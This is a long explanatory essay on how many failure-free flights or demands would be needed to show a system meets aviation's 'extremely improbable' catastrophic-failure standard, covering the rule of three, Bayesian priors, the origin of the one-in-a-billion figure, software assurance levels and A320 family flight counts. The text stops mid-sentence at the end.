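# How many failure-free flights would prove an aircraft type safe: lifetime demand counts and the limits of testing

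## Background: counting demands and what a run without failures shows

The people who approve a safety-critical system before it enters service can look at how it was built and how it behaved under test. Statisticians have mostly studied the test record, asking what many runs without a dangerous failure show about future runs. The question takes an extreme form in civil aviation, where the rules require that no catastrophic failure be anticipated in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A type is an aircraft design that a regulator has approved under a single certificate, together with every aircraft of that design. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) estimates that such a life might include between 10^8 and 10^9 flights, while flight tests before certification might supply only 10^3. On those figures, a type would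 make at least 100,000 times as many flights in service as in testing.

### Demands, and why a design fault has a probability

A demand is one occasion on which the system must work. For an aircraft, the natural choice is a complete flight. For the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, it is one shutdown, and for a car it might be one mile. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, breaks a demand on such a shutdown device into a given starting state, an input that triggers the device, and an output that is either a success or a failure. Analysts must define all of these before they can count demands.

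The probability of failure per demand, p, is the chance that the system fails dangerously on one randomly chosen demand. Few engineers object to using such a number for parts that wear out, but many object to using it for design faults, especially in software, because bugs are not random. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on that input every time until someone fixes the fault. Littlewood (2000) accepts this in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, but argues that the timing of failures is still random because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next occur.

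Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define p precisely as the probability that an input leads to an incorrect output, when inputs are drawn according to their relative frequencies in use. The possible inputs include everything that could reach the program, even bad data from a broken sensor. Any given input always leads to a correct output or always leads to an incorrect one.

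The value of p depends on the conditions a program meets as well as on the program itself. Suppose a flight-control program always mishandles one particular combination of weight, flap setting and gust. If that combination occurs on one flight in a million, p is 10^-6. If the same aircraft moves to windier routes where the combination occurs ten times as often, p rises to 10^-5, even though the code is unchanged.

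Some engineers still think it is a mistake to give software a reliability figure. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0, because the program is either right or wrong. That may be true of the program, but it is little help to an assessor who does not know whether the program is right.

Aviation guidance states its numerical limits per flight hour, whereas a count of flights gives a probability per flight. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on aircraft system safety from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, converts between them by dividing the probability of a failure during a flight of average length by that length in hours. A probability of six in a million on a three-hour flight becomes two in a million per hour. If a failure can happen only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer divides by one hour instead,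 however long the flight, which leaves the number unchanged. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would make a fault that can occur only at landing look ten times rarer, though it would be no less dangerous. The average flight can also mislead when a problem, such as a slow fluid leak, becomes critical only on longer-than-average flights. The manufacturer then has to use a better model of the flight.

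### From one flight to a whole fleet

The chance of getting through one demand without a dangerous failure is 1 − p. If the demands are independent the chances multiply, so the survival probability, the chance that n demands pass with no dangerous failure, is (1 − p)^n. For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, which gives a handier form:

(1 − p)^n = e^(n ln(1 − p)) ≈ e^(−pn)

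The approximation drops a term of about np²/2 from the exponent. With p at 10^-6 and a hundred million flights, that term is 0.00005, which is negligible. The same formula applies to systems that run continuously if p is the failure rate per hour and n is the number of hours.

The chance of a run without failures depends only on the product pn, which is also the expected number of failures. The values below show how this chance falls as the number of flights grows when p is one in a million.

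| Flights (n) | Failures to expect (pn) | Chance of no failure | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 10^4 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10^6 | 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10^8 | 100 | about 4 × 10^-44 | practically certain |

A passenger who took one flight every day would need 27 years to reach ten thousand flights, and would face a 1% risk of disaster over that time. Many people would accept that risk. A regulator overseeing a fleet that makes a hundred million flights with the same p should expect about a hundred disasters, because n is ten thousand times larger.

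One in a million is also a realistic figure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. From 2021 to 2025, there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, with nearly 40 million airline flights a year worldwide, the chance of a year without a fatal accident is less than one in a thousand. These rates cover every cause, so a single system on a single aircraft type has to cause accidents far less often.

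The formula can also be used to find the p a system needs for its planned lifetime. For a 90% chance of survival, pn must be no more than about 0.1. For a system with a lifetime of 10,000 demands, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) get a p of 10^-5 or less in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. A fleet with 10^8 flights ahead of it needs a p of about 10^-9 per flight for the same chance of survival, which is close to the one in a billion per flight hour that regulators usually quote for catastrophic failures.

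### What a clean record supports

Nobody knows p before service. The assessor has a record of r demands without a failure. If the true p is b or worse, the chance of such a record is at most (1 − b)^r, or roughly e^(−br). This chance shrinks as the record grows, and by convention assessors often stop when it reaches 5%, which happens when br equals the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996. Claiming with 95% confidence that p is no worse than b therefore takes about 3/b failure-free demands.

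For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. For a protection system, Littlewood gives about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a p of 10^-3 and 46,000 to support 10^-4. Each tenfold reduction in p requires ten times as many demands, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons in particular and credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done thirty operations of a new kind without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is no higher than about one in ten.

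Likewise, a thousand failure-free test flights of an aircraft support only the claim that p is at most 0.003. An airliner with a p of 0.003 would suffer a catastrophic failure every 333 flights on average. Nobody believes that a new type from an established manufacturer is that dangerous, but the reason for doubting it must come from evidence other than the thousand flights.

All this assumes that no failure occurs. If one does, and engineers find and fix the fault, Littlewood advises against still counting the demands that came before the failure when the system is safety-critical. The fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier history puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero.

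*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence", in its classical sense, means that software with a p worse than b has no more than a 5% chance of passing every test. This limits how often the test would pass a bad system, but it does not mean that the tested system has a 95% chance of being good. Even specialists confuse the two. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), for example, glosses 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claimed property holds, which the derivation above does not show.

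To get a probability about the system itself, the assessor has to say how likely good and bad systems were before the test. Bayes' theorem combines this prior probability with the evidence to give a posterior probability. If half of a thousand systems have a p of one in a million and half have a p of 0.003, and each faces a thousand demands, practically all of the 500 good ones will pass without a failure, and so will about 25 of the bad ones. Of the 525 or so that pass, 500 are good, so a prior of 50% becomes a posterior of 95%. If only ten of the thousand are good, those ten will pass, and so will about fifty of the 990 bad ones. A system that passes then has only a one in six chance of being good, even though the test and its "95% confidence" are the same.

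The 19-in-20 reading is correct if the assessor starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a thousand demands without a failure, that assessor will be 95% sure that p is below 0.003. But this is a strange prior for an aircraft, since it implies a 50% chance that the aircraft fails on more than half of its flights. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no failures. They think it "better to be candid than conservative" and would rather have assessors build what they actually know into the prior.

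An assessor's prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. One prior that Salako and Zhao use as an illustration has an average p of 10^-4 and carries the same weight as about 10,000 failure-free demands. An assessor with this prior needs about 20,000 more to be 95% sure that p is at most 10^-4, while an assessor with a uniform prior needs about 30,000. Whether this saving is justified depends on the reasons for the prior.

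### Independence and the operational profile

Both the 3/b rule and these Bayesian calculations assume two things about the tests. First, the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one demand does not change the chance of failure on the next. Second, the tests are drawn at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input or situation arises in real use.

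Daniels and Tudor think software rarely meets these conditions. They imagine a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and wraps round to zero. After 65,535 runs without failure, an assessor using the 3/b rule would put p below one in twenty thousand, but the program would fail on the next run. They also doubt that hours are interchangeable. Running a million copies for an hour each adds up to a million hours, but this provides no evidence about how any copy would behave in its second hour.

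In a direct reply, Ladkin objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If the device returns to a known state before each demand, with all its memory cleared, no counter can carry over and the demands can be independent. Otherwise they are not independent, and nobody should have used the formula. A flight can therefore count as one demand only if nothing that could affect its outcome carries over from the previous flight. When results depend on one another, a long run without failures may provide very little evidence of safety.

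The operational profile raises a similar dispute. Daniels and Tudor also give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. It could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin treats the date as one of the program's inputs, and argues that a record of past inputs does not usually give any degree of confidence about an input that has never occurred. He gives the example of a maker of coins for tossing who has tested them indoors, in summer, in still air. A customer who means to toss them in a windy beer garden in winter cannot assume that the maker's figures still apply.

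Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in the tests to be identical to the distribution in future use, not just similar. Some software, for example, has a hidden maintenance mode in which the normal function stops working, and one particular combination of inputs switches it on. Service records will rarely contain that combination. If a new user's inputs match the old ones in every other respect but occasionally include it, the software will occasionally fail. Developers also do not always know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

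Ladkin seems to be right about the logic, since cases that break a formula's conditions do not refute it. But this defence greatly limits the formula's use in practice. No year of airline traffic repeats another exactly, and test crews look for trouble instead of flying an ordinary schedule. Such hard tests may well expose more faults per flight than routine service would, but they are not a random sample of it, so even the modest figure of 0.003 does not strictly follow from a thousand test flights without a failure.

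## The certification rule: no catastrophic failure in the life of all aircraft of a type

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner relies mainly on analysis to show that its systems are safe. Its engineers list the ways the systems could fail, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board, and argue that the worst outcomes are rare enough. Tests in flight, on the ground and in simulators support particular steps of the argument. The manufacturer therefore does not have to prove the whole safety claim with a thousand test flights, which could support only a much weaker claim.

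### The legal wording

The requirement is in section 25.1309 of the US standards for transport category aeroplanes, which include airliners. Its present wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule published on 27 August 2024 that took effect a month later. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), numbered AC 25.1309-1B, gives the accompanying guidance. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has almost the same requirement in paragraph CS 25.1309, which appears in its equipment rules, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

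These rules apply to failure conditions, which are defined losses or malfunctions that affect the aircraft or people, whatever combination of failures and errors caused them. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but the system can fail only by giving false alerts, giving misleading information or making no prediction. A short list of failure conditions can therefore cover a very large number of possible faults.

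Engineers grade each condition by the severity of its effects, and the permitted probability falls as the severity rises.

| Severity | Typical effect | The condition may be at most | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10^-3 or less |
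| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 or less |

For catastrophic conditions there is a further requirement, which no probability can satisfy: the condition must not result from a single failure.

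Section 25.4 defines the four probability terms by how often a condition is expected to occur over the lives of aircraft. A probable condition is expected at least once in the life of each aircraft. A remote condition is not expected on every aircraft but may occur several times in the lives of a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of the type. An extremely improbable condition is "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of the type.

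These definitions contain no figures. The figures per flight hour are in the guidance, which is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies.

In a safety assessment, "multiple" deaths means two or more, so a condition that would kill one passenger can count as hazardous rather than catastrophic, with a probability limit a hundred times looser. Canada's regulator asked for any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definition.

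The FAA intends "extremely improbable" to describe a condition so rare that nobody would expect it in service on any transport aeroplane to which the standard applies, which is a broader aim than the definition suggests. But the FAA approves one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer is responsible only for its own type.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Until the 1950s most aircraft systems were fairly simple and self-contained, and regulators could write a rule for each part. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, traces the end of this approach to the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s, which had too many connections and dependencies for part-by-part rules. Regulators began to set a required level of safety and leave the designer to show that the system met it. Concorde's even more complex systems sped up this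 change.

The British authorities worked out the figure for Concorde. According to the FAA's account, they took the probability of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour, and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents. That gave a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined.

A limit on the total was awkward to apply. Nobody could tell whether a design met it until every system on the aircraft had a number and someone had added them all up. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

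10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in its first guidance on the subject in 1982, and the figure has not changed since. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, earlier guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, states that the last step "arbitrarily" assumes about 100 conditions.

The starting accident rate is also uncertain. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is four per ten million hours, and regulators then set the limit at one per ten million because they wanted new designs to do better. This limit of 10^-7 per hour is therefore a fourfold improvement in Vincent's version, but it matches the existing rate in the FAA's. Both versions end at 10^-9, which suggests that the authorities wanted a round number of about the right size.

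The assumption of 100 catastrophic conditions probably matters more. Vincent notes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft. Examples are an unrecoverable loss of control and the loss of all cockpit displays when the pilots are flying by instruments. If an aircraft had 20 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, their probabilities would add up to 2 × 10^-8 per hour, a fifth of the target. With 300, the total would be three times the target, although every condition would still comply.

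### The same number from the life of a fleet

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains the figure in a way that is closer to the legal definition. He takes a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 = 9,900,000, or about 10^7 flight hours

If each of ten subsystems has ten potentially catastrophic failures, and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, each failure can have a probability of at most about 10^-9 per hour.

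The expected number of occurrences of a single condition in the life of the fleet is 10^-9 × 10^7 = 0.01, so the chance that it never occurs is 99%. It seems fair to call that "not anticipated". For all 100 conditions together, the expected number is 1, and if they are independent, the chance that none occurs is only about 37%. Rushby's "none" therefore holds for each condition separately but not for all 100 together. A 90% chance of avoiding them all would require about 10^-10 per hour for each.

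The sum was first published in *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye, and Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. Lloyd and Tye start from 10^-9 and 100 conditions, and find that one or another of the conditions might occur once in thirty-odd years, which they call close to "virtually never". They were checking that a number already in use gave a tolerable result, whereas Rushby works backwards through the sum to explain the number. The number seems to have come from the accident rate, with the fleet used to test whether it made sense.

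The same fleet can be used to check the other terms. Each aircraft flies 99,000 hours in its life, so a condition exactly at the upper limit of its range would occur about this often:

| Term | Limit per flight hour | Events in the life of one aircraft | Events in the life of 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 10^-3 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Remote | 10^-5 | 1 | 99 |
| Extremely remote | 10^-7 | 0.01 | 1 |
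| Extremely improbable | 10^-9 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The words and the numbers roughly agree for a fleet of this size. They disagree for a larger one, because the legal definition depends on the total life of the type, while the numerical range is set per flight hour. In a fleet with a hundred times the exposure, 10^9 hours, a condition with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected to occur once. Under the legal wording, that would be closer to "extremely remote", the term for something that may happen a few times. All 100 conditions together would produce about 100 catastrophes.

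Ladkin points out that fleets have grown greatly since 1982, and cites 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. Yet the FAA's ranges are the same for every type, however many aircraft the manufacturer hopes to sell. A manufacturer that expects a very large fleet would need a figure well below 10^-9 to satisfy the law's wording.

### What the number covers

The limit of 10^-9 applies to each failure condition separately. The FAA defines it as an average, the number of times the condition is expected to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. An individual flight can be riskier than average, for instance because a backup has already failed.

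Averaging over hours can also hide a risk that comes with each take-off. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned essay, describes a system that threatens the aircraft only in the first half hour of a flight, at a rate of 2 × 10^-8 per hour, or 10^-8 per flight. Over a ten-hour flight, this averages 10^-9 per hour, which just passes. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the same system averages 5 × 10^-9 per hour, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours.

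The essay follows an earlier draft of the guidance. Under the 2024 version's one-hour rule for such failures, the system would score 10^-8 and fail on both aircraft.

The figure has only ever applied to some accidents. The British authorities started from a rate of ten severe accidents per 10^7 flight hours, only one of which would come from the aircraft's systems. Section 25.1309 does not apply to the strength of the airframe or to handling in a stall. The limits on failure conditions also exclude engine fragments that burst through their casing and propeller debris, which have their own rules. They also exclude some emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability. The FAA also says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

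The analysis includes no probability for pilot error either, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. If a failure produces a warning that pilots will recognise, and the response does not overload them, the analysis can assume that they respond correctly. A calculated probability of 10^-9 can therefore depend on a judgement about human behaviour that the calculation does not include.

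### How engineers reach such a small number

No manufacturer could measure a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour on a complete system, but it can sometimes calculate such a rate from parts that fail much more often. MathPages gives the example of three components that each fail once in 10,000 hours and all work at the start of a ten-hour flight. Each has a one in a thousand chance of failing during the flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion per flight, or 10^-10 per hour.

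By the 3/b rule, supporting a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour for one component with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours. A single component that had to achieve 10^-10 per hour would need 30 billion, which nobody could test. Redundancy replaces that claim with several that a manufacturer can test, plus the claim that the failures are independent.

Much then depends on whether the channels fail independently. A burst tyre, a fluid leak or one faulty sensor can disable several channels at once, and so can a mistake that a mechanic repeats on each of them. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for shared causes by examining which equipment is installed close together in each zone of the aircraft, and which outside events and design or maintenance errors could affect several systems.

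The calculation also assumes that the backup still works when the aircraft takes off. A latent failure, one that nobody notices when it happens, can leave an aircraft flying for months with less protection than its designers intended. Much of the 2024 rule is about this problem, and Europe has had similar provisions since 2020. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things:

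- Further protection is impractical.
- Once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk is no more than remote.
- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

These limits apply in addition to the requirement for the whole combination. If a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, the main component must fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9. If the main component fails once in 100,000 hours, the backup must have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of having failed unnoticed.

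### An aid to judgement

The FAA describes the probability ranges as aids to engineering judgement. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10^-9 does not make the design compliant. For a very simple and conventional installation, experienced engineers may judge a catastrophic condition extremely improbable from the redundancy, the separation of the channels and the record of similar equipment, without calculating a probability.

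This caution makes sense because component failure rates are usually not precise enough for an accurate estimate, so the guidance gives each limit as "on the order of" a value. For extremely remote and extremely improbable conditions, the FAA will consider a result up to three times the limit, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can pass. For remote conditions the factor is two, and at very low probabilities the agency may accept a larger factor case by case. In Rushby's fleet, 100 conditions at 3 × 10^-9 each would produce about three catastrophes instead of one.

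The agency is much stricter about single failures. Designers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however low its calculated probability of failure, and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

The FAA allows narrow exceptions. It may accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are themselves extremely remote. It may also accept one so physically implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure is implausible.

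This apparent inconsistency exists because nobody could know that a single part had a true failure rate of 10^-12, even though such a part would be safer than many redundant systems. An error in the estimate for a part with no backup could lead to the loss of the aircraft, whereas a redundant system would still have its other components working.

The FAA's main argument for keeping the figures is that fail-safe design, together with this mixture of judgement and calculation, has produced acceptable safety in service. That record is good evidence for the whole process, but it does not show how much the figures contributed. Vincent adds that no systematic process exists for checking the assumptions behind a safety assessment over the operational life of a type. Investigators may return to the original assessment after an accident, but he argues for a full-time process that uses the data aircraft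 already produce.

### Why software has no failure rate

Combining component failure rates does not work for software. Program faults do not develop with wear, and three computers running the same program all contain the same faults. Writing three different programs does not solve the problem. Rushby notes that three versions with a failure probability of 10^-3 each would together reach 10^-9 if they failed independently, but experiments and theory both show that it is unsafe to assume they do.

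The FAA calls a mistake in a requirement, a design or a program an error, and uses "failure" for the result, when a part no longer works as intended. In a simple system, exhaustive tests and direct inspection may find the errors. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so manufacturers may turn to development assurance, which is planned, systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe.

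For software, the FAA accepts DO-178, a set of industry guidelines from the US standards body RTCA. The guidelines sort software into levels from E to A and set objectives for each. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level in DO-178B. The current edition, DO-178C, keeps the levels, but the numbers differ somewhat.

| Software level | Worst condition the software could cause | Objectives in DO-178B | Limit for that condition per flight hour |
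|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 10^-9 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 10^-7 |
| C | Major | 57 | 10^-5 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 10^-3 |
| E | No safety effect | None | No limit |

Level A differs from Level B in one objective, which concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program should deploy the spoilers only if the wheels are carrying weight and spinning. For Level B, the tests need only make the whole decision come out both true and false, which can be done with one test where both conditions are true and one where both are false. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and". For Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which would expose the mistake.

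Finding such mistakes is useful, but Rushby asks how it could make a catastrophic failure a hundred times less likely. Going from Level C to Level B adds eight objectives and lowers the failure-rate limit from 10^-5 to 10^-7, and going from B to A adds one more and lowers it to 10^-9. Nobody has shown that the added objectives reduce the failure rate by anywhere near that much. The Level A tests are also unsuited to measuring a failure rate, because engineers choose them to cover the requirements and the code rather than to match the operational profile.

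Rushby accepts that more objectives should increase confidence that the software does what its requirements specify, though he notes that some specialists dispute even this. He thinks most failures in safety-critical systems come from wrong requirements, and a program can meet those perfectly and still be dangerous. The FAA expects manufacturers to check that the requirements are complete and correct as part of development assurance for the aircraft and its systems, but this check does not produce a failure rate either.

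The FAA's guidance calls for more careful work on software when the consequences of failure are worse, which is sensible even if nobody can measure the benefit. It doesn't claim that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. But the law requires every catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, including those that software errors cause. A manufacturer can calculate a figure below 10^-9 for the hardware and still have no figure for the program that controls it. Rushby proposes filling this gap with the probability that the program contains no faults.

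## The Airbus A320 family: lifetime flights against test flights

The Airbus A320 family is a group of single-aisle jets that entered service in 1988. Rushby assumed a fleet of 100 aircraft when explaining the one-in-a-billion figure, but Airbus had delivered 12,497 aircraft of this family by early 2026, according to a company fact sheet. Regulators treat the family as one type. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) lists the A319, A320 and A321 under a single type certificate number, including the versions with newer engines, sold as the "neo". The family therefore gives real values for n, the flights in the life of a fleet, and for r, the flights made without failure so far.

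### How many flights the family has made

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the number and rate of hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair) for each type, but not the number of flights, which can be estimated by dividing the losses by the rate. The older A320 models have had 32 hull losses at a rate of 0.17 per million departures, which gives about 190 million departures. The neo has had one, at 0.04 per million, which gives 25 million. Together they had made about 215 million flights by the end of 2025, though Boeing's rounding could move the total by several million either way.

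Surf Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article gives a lower total of 176 million flights and 328 million hours. The count is undated and may be older than the delivery figures beside it. Both flight totals are below the 293 million flights that Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports for all makers' fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces.

Two older figures also differ. Rushby and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the A320 series had made over 62 million flights. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) gives a total of about 80 million by 2013, with an average flight time of just under two hours.

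Australian Aviation's *A320 fleet hits over 50 million cycles* (2010) reported Airbus's announcement in June 2010 that the family had passed 50 million flights and that one of its aircraft took off every six seconds, or 5.3 million times a year. At that pace the family would have reached 62 million flights in late 2012 and about 68 million by the end of 2013. The figure of "over 62 million" was therefore probably a year or two old when it appeared, though still true. Reaching 80 million by the end of 2013 would have taken 8.6 million flights a year, which is possible if the fleet was growing quickly or the six-second figure was already out of date.

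The same starting point gives a rough check on the current total. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts more than 16 million flights by the company's fly-by-wire aircraft in 2025. If the A320 family made 14 million of them, and its yearly total has risen in a straight line since 2010, it would have added about 150 million flights to the original 50 million. The pandemic would have reduced this somewhat, but 200 million flights seems a fair round figure for the end of 2025. At Surf Wiki's average of just under 1.9 hours per flight, that is about 370 million hours.

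A more precise figure is hard to get. Even for the world's whole jet fleet in 2025, Airbus counts 35.2 million flights and Boeing 33.1 million departures, because they include different aircraft. But an error of 10 or 20% would barely affect the comparison with test flights.

### A projection for the whole life of the family

The fleet is still growing. In early 2026, Airbus had orders for another 7,196 A320-family aircraft. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, planned to have a successor to the A320 family in service in the mid-2030s. Clearing the backlog in ten years would mean delivering about 720 aircraft a year.

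A simple projection needs four assumptions:

- Airbus delivers every aircraft now on order and no more, which brings the total to 19,693.
- The family made 14 million flights in 2025.
- Those flights were spread over the 11,481 aircraft that Surf Wiki lists as in service, or about 1,220 flights each, and this rate does not change.
- Each aircraft flies for 25 years.

Multiplying 19,693 aircraft by 1,220 flights a year and 25 years of service gives about 600 million flights. The total is about 480 million if each aircraft serves 20 years, and 720 million if each serves 30. Airlines will cancel some orders and place others, and production may well continue after a successor appears.

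A projection based on traffic gives a similar total. Airbus expects long-term passenger traffic growth of about 3.6% a year. If the family's flights grow at that rate from 14 million a year until 2035, the next ten years will add about 170 million flights. A steady decline to zero over the following 25 years would add another 250 million. With the 200 million already flown, the total would be 620 million.

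A lifetime of 600 million flights lies within the range of 10^8 to 10^9 that Rushby and colleagues suggested. It amounts to about 1.2 billion hours if flights average two hours. This assumed average is slightly higher than the past average because neo flights have averaged about 2.2 hours.

### What the test flights add

Rushby and colleagues assume a thousand test flights, a round figure for a typical campaign. On that basis, the A320 family has already made 200,000 flights for every test flight, and will have made 600,000 by the end of its life. The argument would hold even if the assumed figure were far off, since a campaign ten times as long would still leave 60,000 service flights for each test flight. At 14 million flights a year, the family makes a thousand flights in less than forty minutes.

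Some of the flying before certification tests whether the aircraft works reliably in ordinary use. Section 21.35 of the US certification rules requires enough of this "function and reliability" flying to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment work properly. The minimum is 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft.

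Three hundred hours is about 160 flights of the A320's average length. By the 3/b rule, 300 hours without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per hundred hours, which is ten million times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. That much flying could easily expose a pump that overheats every fifty hours, but it has practically no chance of exposing a fault that appears once in a hundred million flights, and the flight-test rule does not require that.

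Rushby and colleagues accept that a thousand flights cannot support a prediction for the whole life of an aircraft type, and suggest that certifiers at first need confidence in only about the next six months. The evidence needed for a lifetime prediction is still worth calculating.

### How many clean flights the requirement implies

Take a lifetime of 10^8 flights, the bottom of the range and only half of what the A320 family has already flown. Suppose that a 90% chance of getting through it without one particular catastrophic failure is good enough to count as "not anticipated". The required p comes from setting the survival probability to 0.9:

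e^(−pn) = 0.9, so p = −ln(0.9) ÷ n = 0.1054 ÷ 10^8 ≈ 1.05 × 10^-9 per flight

To support that value with 95% confidence from clean flights alone takes

2.996 ÷ (1.05 × 10^-9) ≈ 2.8 × 10^9 flights

This is 28 complete fleet lifetimes. The whole A320 fleet, flying as much as it did in 2025, would need about 200 years.

The number of lifetimes does not depend on the size of the fleet. A longer life requires a smaller p, which requires proportionally more testing, so n cancels out and leaves 2.996 ÷ 0.1054 = 28.4. For a fleet with 600 million flights ahead of it, p has to be about 1.8 × 10^-10, and the test would take 17 billion flights. The number of lifetimes does depend on how sure of survival the regulator wants to be.

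| Chance of no failure in 10^8 flights | Largest p per flight | Clean flights needed for 95% confidence | Fleet lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 × 10^-9 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 1.05 × 10^-9 | 2.8 × 10^9 | 28 |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10^-10 | 3.0 × 10^10 | 298 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 × 10^-11 | 3.0 × 10^11 | about 3,000 |

Even an evens chance would take more than four lifetimes of testing before the first passenger boarded.

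Zhao and colleagues doubt that such a test would settle the matter even if someone could run it. They think that over a very long test, the main uncertainties may become whether the tests match real use and whether the testers can always tell a correct output from a wrong one. A checking method that misses one dangerous failure in a billion flights would be useless for this purpose, and nobody could easily show that it was better than that.

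Service experience matches real use by definition, at least for the past. Zhao and colleagues note that the critical flight-control systems of Airbus fleets had flown an enormous amount with apparently no critical failure, though nobody had that evidence before the aircraft entered service. If a particular catastrophic failure has never occurred in 200 million flights, its probability per flight, p, is at most 1.5 × 10^-8 with 95% confidence. That bound is still 14 times too high for the target of a 90% chance of no such failure over 10^8 flights. On its own, the record therefore supports only a rather weak claim about the future. If p were at the upper bound, the chance of another 100 million flights without the failure would be 22%.

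The true p may be far smaller than the bound. A failure-free record of this length is very likely whether p is 10^-9 or 10^-12, so we cannot use it to tell the two apart.

### The hourly limit and the life of the fleet

For Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, the guidance's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour is nearly equivalent to the legal wording about the whole life of a type. The two differ much more for the A320 family.

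By 2013, on Zhao and colleagues' figures, the family had flown roughly 150 million hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have had an expected 0.15 occurrences by then:

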